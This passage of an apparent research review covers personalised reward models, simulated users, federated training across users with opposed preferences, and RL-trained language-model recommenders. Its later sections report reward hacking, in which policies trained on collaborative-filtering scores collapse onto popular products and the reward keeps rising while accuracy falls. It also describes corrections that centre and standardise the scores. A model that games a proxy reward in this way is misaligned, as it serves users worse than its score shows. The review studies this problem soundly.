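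With four comparisons from each user, a small language model (Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights) reached these accuracies:

| Simulated users | Shared reward | Examples in the prompt | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 49.9% | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| Four types | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| 120 PersonalLLM users | 48.8% | 51.1% | 61.3% |

P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the examples from the prompt, because it doesn't process them again for each new answer.

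Four comparisons can show which of two types a user belongs to, but they reveal much less about each user when there are 120 different ones, even if every user is perfectly consistent. Larger language models may also use examples better than the two small ones in this test. But Dong and colleagues had similar trouble with a model of seven billion weights, which reached accuracies between 48% and 51% when given three past comparisons in the prompt.

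### New users and changing tastes

Dong and colleagues tested several methods on new PersonalLLM users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Group Preference Optimization predicted 83% of their choices with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, the same as separate models trained on the full data. The shared reward model predicted 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and briefly fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's answers gave 71% to 73%. So 30 comparisons can be enough if the system has already learned how to use them, but are otherwise of almost no use.

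A user can also say what they want. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an assistant that keeps written notes on each user. If a request is unclear and the notes don't help, it asks a question before acting. If it then makes a mistake, the user corrects it and it updates the notes. The assistant can learn more from a remark such as "I prefer tea when I am sleepy" than from a single comparison.

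They tested the assistant on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on shopping with 20. In the shopping tasks, it had to choose one of three products or none. Halfway through, the users' tastes changed. These are the success rates in tests after each round of learning, when the assistant had only its notes to go on:

| Assistant | Household, original tastes | Household, new tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, new tastes |
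|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the user's tastes changed in the household tasks, the assistant that only asked questions ended up performing worse than one with no notes. Its old notes seemed to answer every request, so it stopped asking and kept acting on the old tastes. The same decline did not occur in the shopping tasks, perhaps because the new tastes were easier to learn.

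Liang and colleagues proved that an assistant that accepts corrections makes about one mistake per change of taste, provided each correction reveals the right action. Their simulated shoppers gave more informative corrections than most people would, because a program told the assistant exactly which feature had ruled out a product. A real customer may return the product or stop using the service without explaining why.

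How long feedback stays useful also depends on how often tastes change. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that people's general preferences about chatbots last, but it is weak evidence about their taste in films.

### What simulated users can settle

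Most claims that a few comparisons are enough are based on simulated users. PersonalLLM can simulate any number of users by adding up the scores of ten reward models, with different weights for each user. It has 10,402 prompts, each with eight good answers that these users can disagree about. The usual alternative is to tell a model to judge as a person of a certain age or profession would, but users simulated this way agree much more often. One answer won a majority of their votes for nearly 90% of prompts, compared with only about half for PersonalLLM's users.

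Zollo and colleagues also asked 1,000 of their simulated users survey questions. The spread of answers scored 0.839 for similarity to that of the US public, where 1 is a perfect match. No language model in an earlier study had scored as high. But a population can have a realistic spread of opinions even if none of its members resembles a real person, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely imitate human behaviour.

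This way of creating users also favours some of the methods under test, because LoRe and PReF use reward factorisation, which assumes the same weighted sum. Each new simulated user is another mixture of the same ten models, whereas a new person may care about something that none of them measures. PersonalLLM is therefore useful for finding methods that fail even under favourable conditions, but developers can't use it to work out how many comparisons to ask real customers for.

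Kirk and colleagues tested simulation by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. The simulated users put the four chatbots in nearly the same overall order as the real ones, but when GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite chatbot only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32%. It also ranked the chatbot listed first as the best in 45% of those trials and the one listed last in 7%.

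In Kirk and colleagues' conversations, the simulated users were more polite, more agreeable and more alike than the real ones. One reason may be the type of model researchers choose to simulate users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models tuned to be good assistants are not the best at imitating the people who use them.

The comparison between the personal and pooled chatbots matters most here. Real participants picked the personal chatbot's first answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled one's 28.5%. After full conversations, they rated the personal chatbot 5.8 points out of 100 above the unmodified one, and the pooled chatbot 4.3 points above it. The pooled chatbot therefore achieved about three quarters of the personal one's improvement. When GPT-4o judged the same conversations, it rated the pooled chatbot slightly higher than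 the personal one.

### What identified people add

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links 68,371 scored answers to the pseudonymous IDs of 1,500 people, or about 46 scores each. The small advantage of Kirk and colleagues' personal chatbot roughly shows how much 46 scores per person can help. It may understate the benefit, because participants wrote their own prompts. People who care about different things ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn some of their preferences from the topic alone.

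PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two participants rarely judged the same answers, which also makes it hard to measure how much they disagree. The TL;DR annotators did judge some of the same summaries, but they were paid labellers rating short texts, not users choosing something for themselves. Dong and colleagues could not say how consistent these annotators were, so 68% accuracy could be poor or close to the best possible.

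### Asking the same person twice

If a person chooses their favourite of two options with probability p each time, two separate answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistent people's preferences are. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. If they pick the answer they usually prefer with probability p each time, 68% agreement gives p = 0.8, so even a perfect model of these people could predict at most about 80% of their choices. When they had originally called one answer "much" better, they agreed with themselves 74% of the time, which raises the limit to about 85%. When they had called it "slightly" better, they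 agreed 59% of the time, not far above chance.

The same study trained one reward model for all users, with each user's personal information as an input. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people it had not been trained on. If the ceiling is 85%, learning each person's taste could add at most about 12 points. But that ceiling is estimated from only 46 repeated answers, and could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%.

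Asking people the same question more than once distinguishes disagreement from noise. If people agree with themselves more often than with each other, the gap reflects real differences in taste. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) builds this check into a benchmark for robots, repeating 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant and giving more weight to people who answer consistently.

Inconsistent annotators can skew results as well as add noise. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM and a set of harm ratings called PluriHarms, and found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If their errors had been random, they would have tended to cancel out.

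A repeat test can also miss problems. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The answers are consistent, but a model trained on them learns how the annotator reads the question. Someone who always picks the answer on the left also looks consistent, unless the second test swaps the positions. People may remember their answers if the gap between tests is very short, and their tastes may change if it is long.

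### The measurement that would decide it

An experiment could settle the question by recruiting several hundred identified people and asking each for about 200 comparisons over a few weeks. Some pairs would be the same for everyone, to measure disagreement, and some would come up again a few days later with the positions swapped, to estimate each person's ceiling. Researchers would train personal models on each person's first 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 answers and test them on later ones. They would compare these models with a shared reward and with a model trained on that person's answers alone, then calculate

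share of the possible gain = (personal accuracy − shared accuracy) / (ceiling − shared accuracy)

If the shared reward scores 65%, the ceiling is 80% and a personal model reaches 71% after 20 comparisons, those comparisons have captured 40% of the possible gain from personalisation. A similar result for most users would support the claim that a few comparisons are enough. If the share of the gain stayed near zero until 100 comparisons, the sceptics would be right that feedback is too scarce. If the ceiling were only a point or two above the shared reward, more feedback would hardly help. The results should be reported for each user, because an average could hide people like the one whose choices the shared reward predicted worse than chance.

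## Whether training across users who disagree helps or harms

Few users give enough feedback to train a model on their own, so most personalised methods also use feedback from other users. A user may not benefit from the feedback of someone who wants the opposite. Methods that sort users into clusters, such as FedBiscuit and MaxMin-RLHF, assume that averaging over users with opposing preferences makes the model worse. FedAvg followed by fine-tuning on each device assumes that averaging does no harm, or that a little local training corrects it.

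### Forty clients in four groups

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, tested these assumptions against each other. They had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. For half the prompts, one answer was elementary and the other was at PhD level. For the rest, one was humorous and the other was not. Each of 40 simulated clients then judged 650 pairs of each kind, according to fixed preferences:

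- Group 1 prefers elementary and humorous answers.
- Group 2 prefers elementary answers without humour.
- Group 3 prefers PhD-level and humorous answers.
- Group 4 prefers PhD-level answers without humour.

Groups 1 and 4 disagree about everything, and so do groups 2 and 3.

A small reward model learned from these choices in several ways. "Pooled" training put all the comparisons on one server, without telling the model who had made them. "Separate" training fitted one pooled model to each true group. In federated training, five clients took part in each round and trained for 30 steps before the server averaged their models. After 200 rounds, each client fine-tuned its starting model on its own comparisons. These are the average accuracies on held-out comparisons before fine-tuning and after ten steps of it:

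| Starting model | Equal groups, before | Equal groups, after | Unequal groups, before | Unequal groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50.5% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| Separate, true groups | 92.2% | 91.5% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| FedAvg | 50.4% | 93.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| FedAvg, groups sampled evenly | – | – | 55.0% | 92.4% |

With ten clients in each group, the federated model started no better than chance. Ten steps later, it led the separate models built from the true groups by two percentage points, while the pooled model had hardly improved. That lead amounts to only 40 of 2,000 test comparisons in a single run. The result is strong evidence that mixing users with opposing preferences did no lasting harm in this experiment, but much weaker evidence that it helped.

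The separate models were also trained differently from the federated one. Kim's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the experiment, removes this difference by running FedAvg within each true group. The single model trained across all the groups still overtook the group models after a little fine-tuning.

### How opposed preferences cancel

Kim and colleagues divide what a reward model learns into detecting the feature that distinguishes the answers, such as difficulty, and determining which side is better. The clients agree about the feature and disagree only about which side is better.

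A model with two parameters shows why this matters. Let b be how strongly the model detects difficulty and w be the side it favours. The reward gap between a harder and an easier answer is then b × w. Ana wants a gap of 1 and Ben wants a gap of −1. For both users, training starts from b = 0.5 and w = 0 and uses gradient descent on ½(b × w − target)² with a step size of 0.5.

| Local steps before averaging | Ana | Ben | Average |
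|---|---|---|---|
| One | b = 0.5, w = 0.25 | b = 0.5, w = −0.25 | b = 0.5, w = 0 |
| Two | b = 0.61, w = 0.47 | b = 0.61, w = −0.47 | b = 0.61, w = 0 |

If the server averages after one step, the model returns to where it started. If it averages after two steps, the changes in w still cancel, but b has risen. The change in b depends on the error multiplied by w, and Ben's error and w both have the opposite sign to Ana's, so the product is the same for both. Pooled training never moves b because, as in the one-step case, it combines Ana's and Ben's corrections after every step.

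A higher b makes later fine-tuning faster. Starting from w = 0, one step moves Ana's reward gap to 0.125 if b is 0.5, and to 0.5 if b is 1.

*FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this for linear regression. When the clients' targets are different combinations of the same few features, FedAvg finds those features with two or more local steps, but not with one. The theorem assumes that clients know their exact average loss, as if they had unlimited data, and that their targets vary enough to cover every feature.

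The experiments with language models fit this account. FedAvg's advantage over pooled training grew as Kim and colleagues increased the number of local steps from 1 to 30, and largely disappeared when they cut the learning rate tenfold. FedAvg apparently has an advantage only when the clients' models move some distance from the shared model before the server averages them.

Cancellation also keeps the shared model's reward gaps small, which makes its mistakes easy to reverse. With equal groups, the average reward gap on comparisons the model got wrong was −2.3 for FedAvg and −15.8 for pooled training. Ten steps of fine-tuning corrected 92% of FedAvg's mistakes but only 21% of the pooled model's. Kim and colleagues also found that, after one training step, each part of the gradient changed by an average of about 10% for FedAvg and 114% for the pooled model, so FedAvg's successive steps pushed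 in nearly the same direction.

The pooled model was trained without data on which user gave each answer, a limitation that many pooled methods don't have. P-RLHF and LoRe use this data and store something like w for each user, so Ana's and Ben's choices need not conflict. Kim and colleagues didn't test any method of this kind, so their results don't show that federated training beats pooled training when the server can tell users apart.

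### When one side outnumbers the other

In the unequal version, the two elementary groups had 15 clients each and the two PhD groups had five each. The federated model started at 61.8% accuracy. A model that always chose the elementary answer would be right for three quarters of the clients on difficulty and, on average, half the time on humour, giving an overall accuracy of 62.5%.

Ten steps of fine-tuning did not improve this model. The first step moved 97% of its mistakes in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them. The average gap on these mistakes was −27. If each step moved a gap by 0.5, a client would need 54 steps to reverse a gap of that size, compared with about five for a gap of −2.3.

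Kim and colleagues then changed only the choice of clients. Each round included one client from every group and a fifth client chosen at random. Accuracy after ten steps rose to 92.4% and was above 90% in every group.

Being outnumbered can't fully explain the stall. The clients were evenly split on humour, but the model started at about 10% for group 4, which is possible only if it was usually wrong about humour as well as difficulty. Group 2 also adapted slowly, despite having 15 clients. In Kim's earlier experiment, the four groups had 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, which divides users evenly on both questions. The single federated model still performed best there. An even split on every question may therefore matter more than equal group sizes, and a lopsided split on one question may also affect others that depend on the same weights.

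### Finding the groups first

Even sampling requires knowing the groups. FedGD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, looks for them during training:

1. For the first 200 rounds, the server trains several temporary models, usually four. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the one that best predicts its validation comparisons, and the server resets the temporary models to a common starting point.
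2. The server fixes the groups, discards the temporary models and trains one new reward model for another 200 rounds. It samples the groups evenly and gives each group's average equal weight.
3. Each client fine-tunes that reward model on its own comparisons.

Unlike ordinary clustering, FedGD uses groups only to decide who takes part in training, so the groups can be approximate. With two temporary models instead of four, it put groups 1 and 2 together and groups 3 and 4 together. This still balanced elementary against PhD-level answers, and accuracy after ten steps was 91.0%, compared with 92.4% when it found all four groups.

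The main comparison gave the federated methods 400 rounds in total. The last column is for real annotators, who needed more fine-tuning:

| Method | Equal groups, 10 steps | Unequal groups, 10 steps | Unequal groups, 80 steps | Real annotators, 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training alone | 50.0% | 51.3% | 58.7% | 54.6% |
| Pooled | 53.7% | 56.9% | 62.6% | 61.0% |
| FedBiscuit | 66.9% | 77.9% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
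| FedAvg | 92.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 63.0% |
| FedGD | 94.6% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 64.4% |

With unequal groups, doubling the number of rounds raised ordinary FedAvg from 61.8% to 90.6%. FedGD uses those extra rounds to find groups, so in a fair comparison its advantage after ten steps is about two points rather than thirty. After 80 steps the two methods perform equally well, so the imbalance slowed federated training but didn't prevent it from working.

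Even the two-point difference is uncertain, because all the results come from one random seed. On equal groups, FedAvg scored 93.5% after 200 rounds and 92.5% after 400, so differences of this size can appear without any real improvement.

FedBiscuit's low scores are weak evidence about clustering in general, because it makes all clusters the same size and so can't represent groups of 15 and 5. Separate models for the true groups are a better test, and they scored about 92%.

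### Real annotators

The real users were 34 people who had made 144,502 comparisons of summaries in the TL;DR dataset. FedGD's accuracy was 64.4% and FedAvg's was 63.0%, a difference of about 24 of 1,700 test comparisons. Chance alone typically moves an accuracy measured on that many comparisons by more than a percentage point. FedGD also led by 1.8 and 0.9 points with two larger language models, which makes a small benefit more likely but doesn't establish one.

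These annotators also provide only a mild test of disagreement. The most active of them mostly agreed with each other in Dong and colleagues' data, so there may have been few opposing preferences to cancel out.

FedGD beat local training by ten points, but the comparison was uneven, which weakens the evidence for learning from others. Each local model trained for 240 steps of 16 comparisons, less than one pass through the average annotator's data. In FedAvg, the average annotator contributed about 1,800 steps over 400 rounds before fine-tuning began. Nobody has reported how a local model would do with equally long training. The gap was also smaller with the strongest language model, Gemma-2B, where local training reached 67.7% and FedGD 72.4%.

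### Which users reveal the shared features

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies the same question for reward factorisation, in which the system knows who gave each answer and has to learn both the shared features and each user's weights, λᵢ. A sufficient condition for doing this efficiently is that the matrix

G = average over users of λᵢλᵢᵀ

has full rank, which means that every combination of features matters to at least one user.

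Suppose the features are difficulty and humour, and half the users have weights (1, 0) while the other half have (−1, 0). Their average weight on difficulty is zero, but G contains the average squared weight, which is 1, so both halves help the system learn what difficulty is. Neither half reveals anything about humour, and G's entry for humour is zero. Adding users with weights (0, 1) would fill that gap. Variety in what people care about therefore helps training, and opposite opinions about the same feature do no damage.

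The four groups in the FedGD experiment satisfy this condition even when their sizes are unequal, so the clients' choices contained enough information to learn both features. The stall at 61.8% therefore came from how FedAvg combined the clients' models.

Kang's exact condition is weaker than full rank and covers only features that could change a recommendation. When it holds, a system that favours its current best guesses loses a limited total amount of reward however long it runs. The proof requires every user's favourite answer to lead the runner-up by some minimum gap, which is unrealistic for someone torn between two films. In simulations with ten users, the last mistake came after between 103,000 and 380,000 comparisons, depending on the settings. That is at least 10,000 comparisons per user, so mistakes can continue well beyond the amount of feedback anyone would give.

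Kang also argues that diversity is necessary, because without it the total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This part of the result is doubtful, because the diversity condition can fail only if some pairs of models give users almost identical rewards but recommend different answers. The minimum gap rules out such pairs, since a tiny change in rewards can't put the runner-up ahead. The lower bound therefore applies to no cases.

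### How disagreement slows convergence

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, analyses federated DPO and reaches a less favourable conclusion about disagreement. When all N clients take part in every round, the bound is

average squared gradient ≤ 2D / (ηER) + 2Lηζ² / N + 8L²η²Eκ²

A small gradient means the shared policy has nearly stopped improving on the clients' average loss. D is the initial excess loss, η the step size, E the number of local steps per round and R the number of rounds. ζ² is the noise in the gradients, L again limits how quickly the slope can change, and κ² is the same measure of disagreement that Jiang and Sarkar use.

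If L and D are 1, η is 0.01, E is 10 and κ² is 10, the first term falls to 0.02 after 1,000 rounds, while the last term, which reflects disagreement, stays at 0.08. Halving the step size cuts the disagreement term to 0.02 but doubles the number of rounds it takes to bring the first term down to the same level. Training across clients who disagree more therefore requires smaller steps and more rounds.

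Jiang adds a lower bound, meant to show that no algorithm can avoid the harm from disagreement. In one form, the bound is proportional to Eκ² and never shrinks. This conflicts with the upper bound, in which a small enough step size and enough rounds bring every term close to zero.

The experiments don't show much harm either. Five clients with 120 comparisons each trained a small language model. The final error fell from about 0.87 with one local step per round to 0.10 with three and 0.04 with six. Jiang explains that the step size was so small that the disagreement term was negligible.

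The bound is compatible with the FedGD results because the bound applies to the shared policy before any fine-tuning. Extra local steps let the clients' models drift apart, which can make the shared policy worse for the average user. In the example with b and w, the same drift teaches the model to detect difficulty. A developer who plans to deploy one policy should limit the drift, while one who plans to fine-tune for each user may want to allow more.

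### Majority taste in recommenders

None of these experiments involved recommendation, so applying their results to recommenders is inference. Recommenders normally have unequal groups, because many people like the popular films and few share any particular niche taste. *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024) reports that collaborative filtering favours mainstream users, and that niche users need more passes of training before their recommendations reach their best. FedAvg likewise served minority groups well only after longer training. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that weighting users' errors differently in training made quality more even across users, an idea similar to FedGD's even sampling.

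If the parallel holds, a developer should not choose a shared model by its accuracy before personalisation. With unequal groups, ordinary FedAvg started seven points ahead of the evenly sampled version but was 31 points behind after ten steps. A recommender that performs well on average may fit majority taste so closely that a niche user's few ratings can't change its recommendations.

The risk is greatest for systems that average all their weights, as FedRLHF's algorithm does. Federated collaborative filtering never averages the users' lists, but mainstream viewers still supply most of the corrections to the films' lists.

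Sampling groups equally would also be harder to apply when their sizes differ more than in the FedGD experiment, where the largest groups were three times the size of the smallest. If 95% of a service's users were mainstream and 5% belonged to a niche, sampling the two groups equally would make each niche user's phone train 19 times as often as a mainstream user's. With hundreds of small niches, the shared model could depend heavily on the habits of a few people.

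## Whether a personal reward produces personal recommendations

The accuracies reported for LoRe, VRF and FedGD are all for reward models. Users see only what the policy recommends or writes, not the reward model itself. Most research on personal rewards assumes that the policy will follow the reward.

For language models, the link between a personal reward model's accuracy and how well it guides the language model can be weak. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) ranked personal reward models by how accurately they predicted preferences, then by how well a language model guided by each one could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.08 to 0.31. Ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models was also the better guide only 54% to 66% of the time. Poor benchmarks may cause part of the mismatch. *Personalized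 RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its own benchmark track the quality of the resulting policy much more closely than scores on other benchmarks.

Recommenders face a further difficulty, because a policy can remain accurate on average while showing more and more people the same few items.

### Fewer products for the same users

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a small language model to recommend products. The model first learned to predict the next product from a user's history. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using scores from SASRec as the reward. SASRec is a collaborative-filtering model, kept fixed here, that rates a product for a user with a given history. The reward was personal because the same shampoo could earn a different score for each user.

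The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization, which OneRec uses in a modified form. For each user, the policy proposes 16 products. As in OneRec, a product's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that user's proposals. Training favours products with positive advantages. Training also limits how far one update can move the policy, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

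The Amazon Beauty data had 15,750 test users and 7,819 products. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different products that the policy ranked first for at least one user from 1,317 to 837. The hit rate, which is the share of users whose actual next product was in their top ten, barely changed, from 8.51% to 8.43%. When SASRec ranked the whole catalogue for the same users, it put 3,407 different products first. The reward contained plenty of information about individuals, but much of it wasn't reflected in the policy's recommendations.

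Picking products at random would also produce lots of variety, but SASRec's variety was useful. Its hit rate was 6.95%, compared with 1.30% for a single ranking that gave every user the products with the highest average scores.

The overall hit rate held steady, but it fell from 3.46% to 3.15% for users whose next product was of medium popularity. On a second dataset, Amazon Sports, the hit rate for such users fell from 1.23% to 0.54%, and the number of different products ranked first fell from 840 to 169.

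### An old bias by a new route

Recommender systems tend to recommend popular items more than users' tastes justify, a problem known as popularity bias. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2019) grouped film viewers by their interest in popular titles and found that many algorithms recommended mostly popular films even to viewers who preferred obscure ones. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise found that recommendations were skewed furthest towards popular items for users with niche tastes.

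Reinforcement learning could add to this bias or reduce it. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (May 2026) studied popularity bias in recommenders that generate items the way a language model generates words, but left those trained with reinforcement learning for future work. Li and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on these remaining recommenders. In their Beauty test, the products that lost first place were typically less popular than those that kept it.

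### The part of the score that everyone shares

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score for user u and item i = m(i) + e(u, i)

The first part, m(i), is the item's average score across many users' histories. The second, e(u, i), is the difference between this user's score and that average. They estimated the averages from 4,000 histories and trained a policy on each part alone. The policy trained on the averages ranked only 32 different Beauty products first. The one trained on the differences ranked 1,830 first, more than before reinforcement learning.

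A small example shows how the average can take over. Suppose a scorer gives Ana, Ben and three films these scores:

| | Documentary | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben's score | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Ana's remainder | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Ben's remainder | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

Ranking directly by score gives Ana the documentary and Ben the thriller. Suppose instead that a policy is still learning to distinguish between them, and proposes all three films to each. Ana's advantages are 0.93 for the documentary, −1.39 for the thriller and 0.46 for the comedy. Ben's are the same with the documentary and thriller swapped. The sums are −0.46 for the documentary, −0.46 for the thriller and +0.93 for the comedy. The policy becomes more likely to show both of them the comedy, although it is neither person's favourite.

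With the remainders as rewards, Ana's advantages are 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and Ben's are −1.22, 1.22 and 0. The two users' advantages add up to zero for each film, so the policy can improve only by distinguishing Ana from Ben.

A policy that sees each user's history could eventually learn to do this with the original scores too, but favouring the comedy is an easier way to earn reward. The experiments show that the averages contribute to the loss of variety, but not how much they contribute or whether the loss happens exactly as in this example.

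Popularity only partly explains a product's average score. The number of times people had bought or reviewed a product accounted for 38% of the variation in average scores on Beauty and 67% on Sports. A scorer can therefore favour some products across users for reasons other than popularity.

### Two corrections and what they cost

The first correction, centring, subtracts each item's average from its score. The second, standardising, also divides the result by the item's standard deviation across users.

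Standardising matters when some items divide people more than others. Suppose Ana's remainder is 3 for a horror film and 2 for a documentary. Centring favours the horror film. But if users' scores for the horror film have a standard deviation of 4 and those for the documentary have one of 1, the standardised rewards are 0.75 and 2. The documentary now comes first, because Ana's liking for it is much more unusual. (To avoid inflating tiny differences, the method sets a minimum for the standard deviation.)

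These are the results when the language model represented each product by a short sequence of codes, as OneRec does with videos:

| Reward | Beauty, products ranked first | Beauty, hit rate | Sports, products ranked first | Sports, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Original score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
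| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Centred score | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Standardised score | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |

The random reward left variety almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically reduce it. Both corrections more than doubled the number of products ranked first on Beauty, and standardising raised that number almost tenfold on Sports.

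On Beauty, centring lowered the hit rate by 0.3 percentage points compared with the original score, and standardising lowered it by about 0.25. The drop was among people who bought popular products. With standardising, their hit rate fell from 15.56% to 14.16%, while the rate for people whose next product was of medium popularity rose from 3.15% to 4.01%. On Sports, both corrections made recommendations more accurate overall.

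A developer can subtract only part of the average. On Beauty, subtracting half of it left 1,349 different products ranked first and a hit rate of 8.50%, which is practically the same accuracy as before reinforcement learning, with slightly more variety. Subtracting three quarters raised the number of products to 1,624 and lowered the hit rate to 8.41%.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with a single code for each product. The corrections again increased variety compared with the original score, this time without lowering the overall hit rate. But on Sports, even with standardising, only 366 different products were ranked first, compared with 463 before reinforcement learning. The corrections also increased variety with three other scorers in place of SASRec and, on Beauty, with two larger language models.

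Two of the more obvious remedies did little. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong raised the Beauty count only from 837 to 847, and rescaling the scores separately for each user lowered it to 699. Rescaling doesn't address the problem because dividing all of Ana's scores by the same number, or subtracting the same number from them, still leaves the comedy ahead of the thriller. A penalty for popular products worked better, raising the Beauty count to 1,377 with a hit rate of 8.52%, but the count on Sports reached only 349.

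The reward in the last row of the table is 1 if the policy proposes the product the user chose next, with a penalty for wrong proposals. It had a higher hit rate than the standardised score in three of the four settings, and ranked more products first in both settings with single codes. This weakens the case for using collaborative-filtering scores as rewards. The reward needs no model of the user's taste, but it is still personal, since a product earns the 1 only for users who chose it.

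### Warning signs in 2025

The exact-match reward came from earlier work in which collaborative-filtering scores performed badly. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReRe, which trains language-model recommenders with Group Relative Policy Optimization. If one of 16 proposals is the right item, its advantage is 3.87 and every wrong proposal gets −0.26, however plausible it was. ReRe therefore adds a ranking penalty, which is larger for wrong items to which the policy gave a higher probability. If the policy ranks three items and the second is right, the first gets a penalty of two thirds and the third a penalty of one third.

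On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, training a policy with this combined reward gave a hit rate of 17.07%, compared with 8.89% when SASRec's scores were the reward. SASRec itself reached 10.88%, so the policy trained on its scores was less accurate than SASRec. On toys, the combined reward gave 11.25%, SASRec's scores as the reward gave 4.37%, and SASRec itself reached 5.81%. During training, the average SASRec reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

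Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *MiniOneRec*, an open-source system modelled on OneRec. When they replaced the ranking penalty with SASRec's scores, accuracy dropped significantly. Both teams suspected reward hacking, but neither looked for the part of the score that caused it.

Accuracy suffered much more in ReRe than in Li and colleagues' Beauty experiment. One possible reason is that ReRe's comparison of rewards began with a language model that had no training in recommendation and had to learn the task from the reward. Li and colleagues' model had already learned from users' histories and could stay accurate while its recommendations became less varied.

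### Comparing rewards within groups of users

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how training compares rewards rather than to the rewards themselves. They argue that the standard method favours majority tastes.

Suppose recommendations for majority users earn an average reward of 0.8 and those for minority users earn 0.3, perhaps because minority tastes are harder to satisfy. If three quarters of a batch comes from the majority, the batch average is 0.675. A recommendation that earns 0.5 from a minority user is well above that group's average but below the batch average, so training makes it less likely. Training also makes a recommendation that earns 0.7 from a majority user more likely, even though that is below the majority's average.

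Their method sorts users into clusters and keeps a running record of each cluster's rewards:

advantage = (reward − the cluster's average so far) / the cluster's standard deviation so far

The minority recommendation is now 0.2 above its cluster's average and gets a positive advantage.

Wang and colleagues' own formula weakens this argument. In it, the standard method compares only proposals made in response to one user's prompt. It doesn't average rewards across users, so the majority's rewards never enter the minority's average.

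Their numerical example reveals a different imbalance. If each proposal either succeeds or fails and the success rate is p, the average size of the advantage is

2 × √(p × (1 − p))

The average size of the advantage is 0.6 for users with a success rate of 90% or 10%, and 1 for users with a success rate of 50%. Users with success rates near 50% therefore influence training most, whether or not they are in the majority. The new method doesn't remove this imbalance. A cluster with success rate p has a long-run average reward of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and putting these into the method's formula gives the same advantages as before.

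The method could also help when every proposal fails. For a user with a 10% success rate, eight independent proposals will all fail 43% of the time. The standard method then gives every proposal an advantage of zero and learns nothing from them. The personalised method compares the failures with the cluster's average and makes them less likely.

Wang and colleagues used MovieLens for content recommendation and grouped users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. A language model saw a user's profile and recent films and chose the next film from a short list. In training, the list had four films, three of them picked at random from those the user hadn't watched.

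| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Comparison within each cluster's part of the batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Replacing the cluster labels with random ones reduced the personalised method's accuracy to 72.0%, and putting everybody in one cluster reduced it to 73.0%. Most of the gain seems to depend on meaningful clusters, even though the clusters describe demographics, not tastes in film. In a separate comparison with the same language model and four options, the personalised method was 65.8% accurate and the standard one was 63.8% accurate, so the gain may be closer to two points than four.

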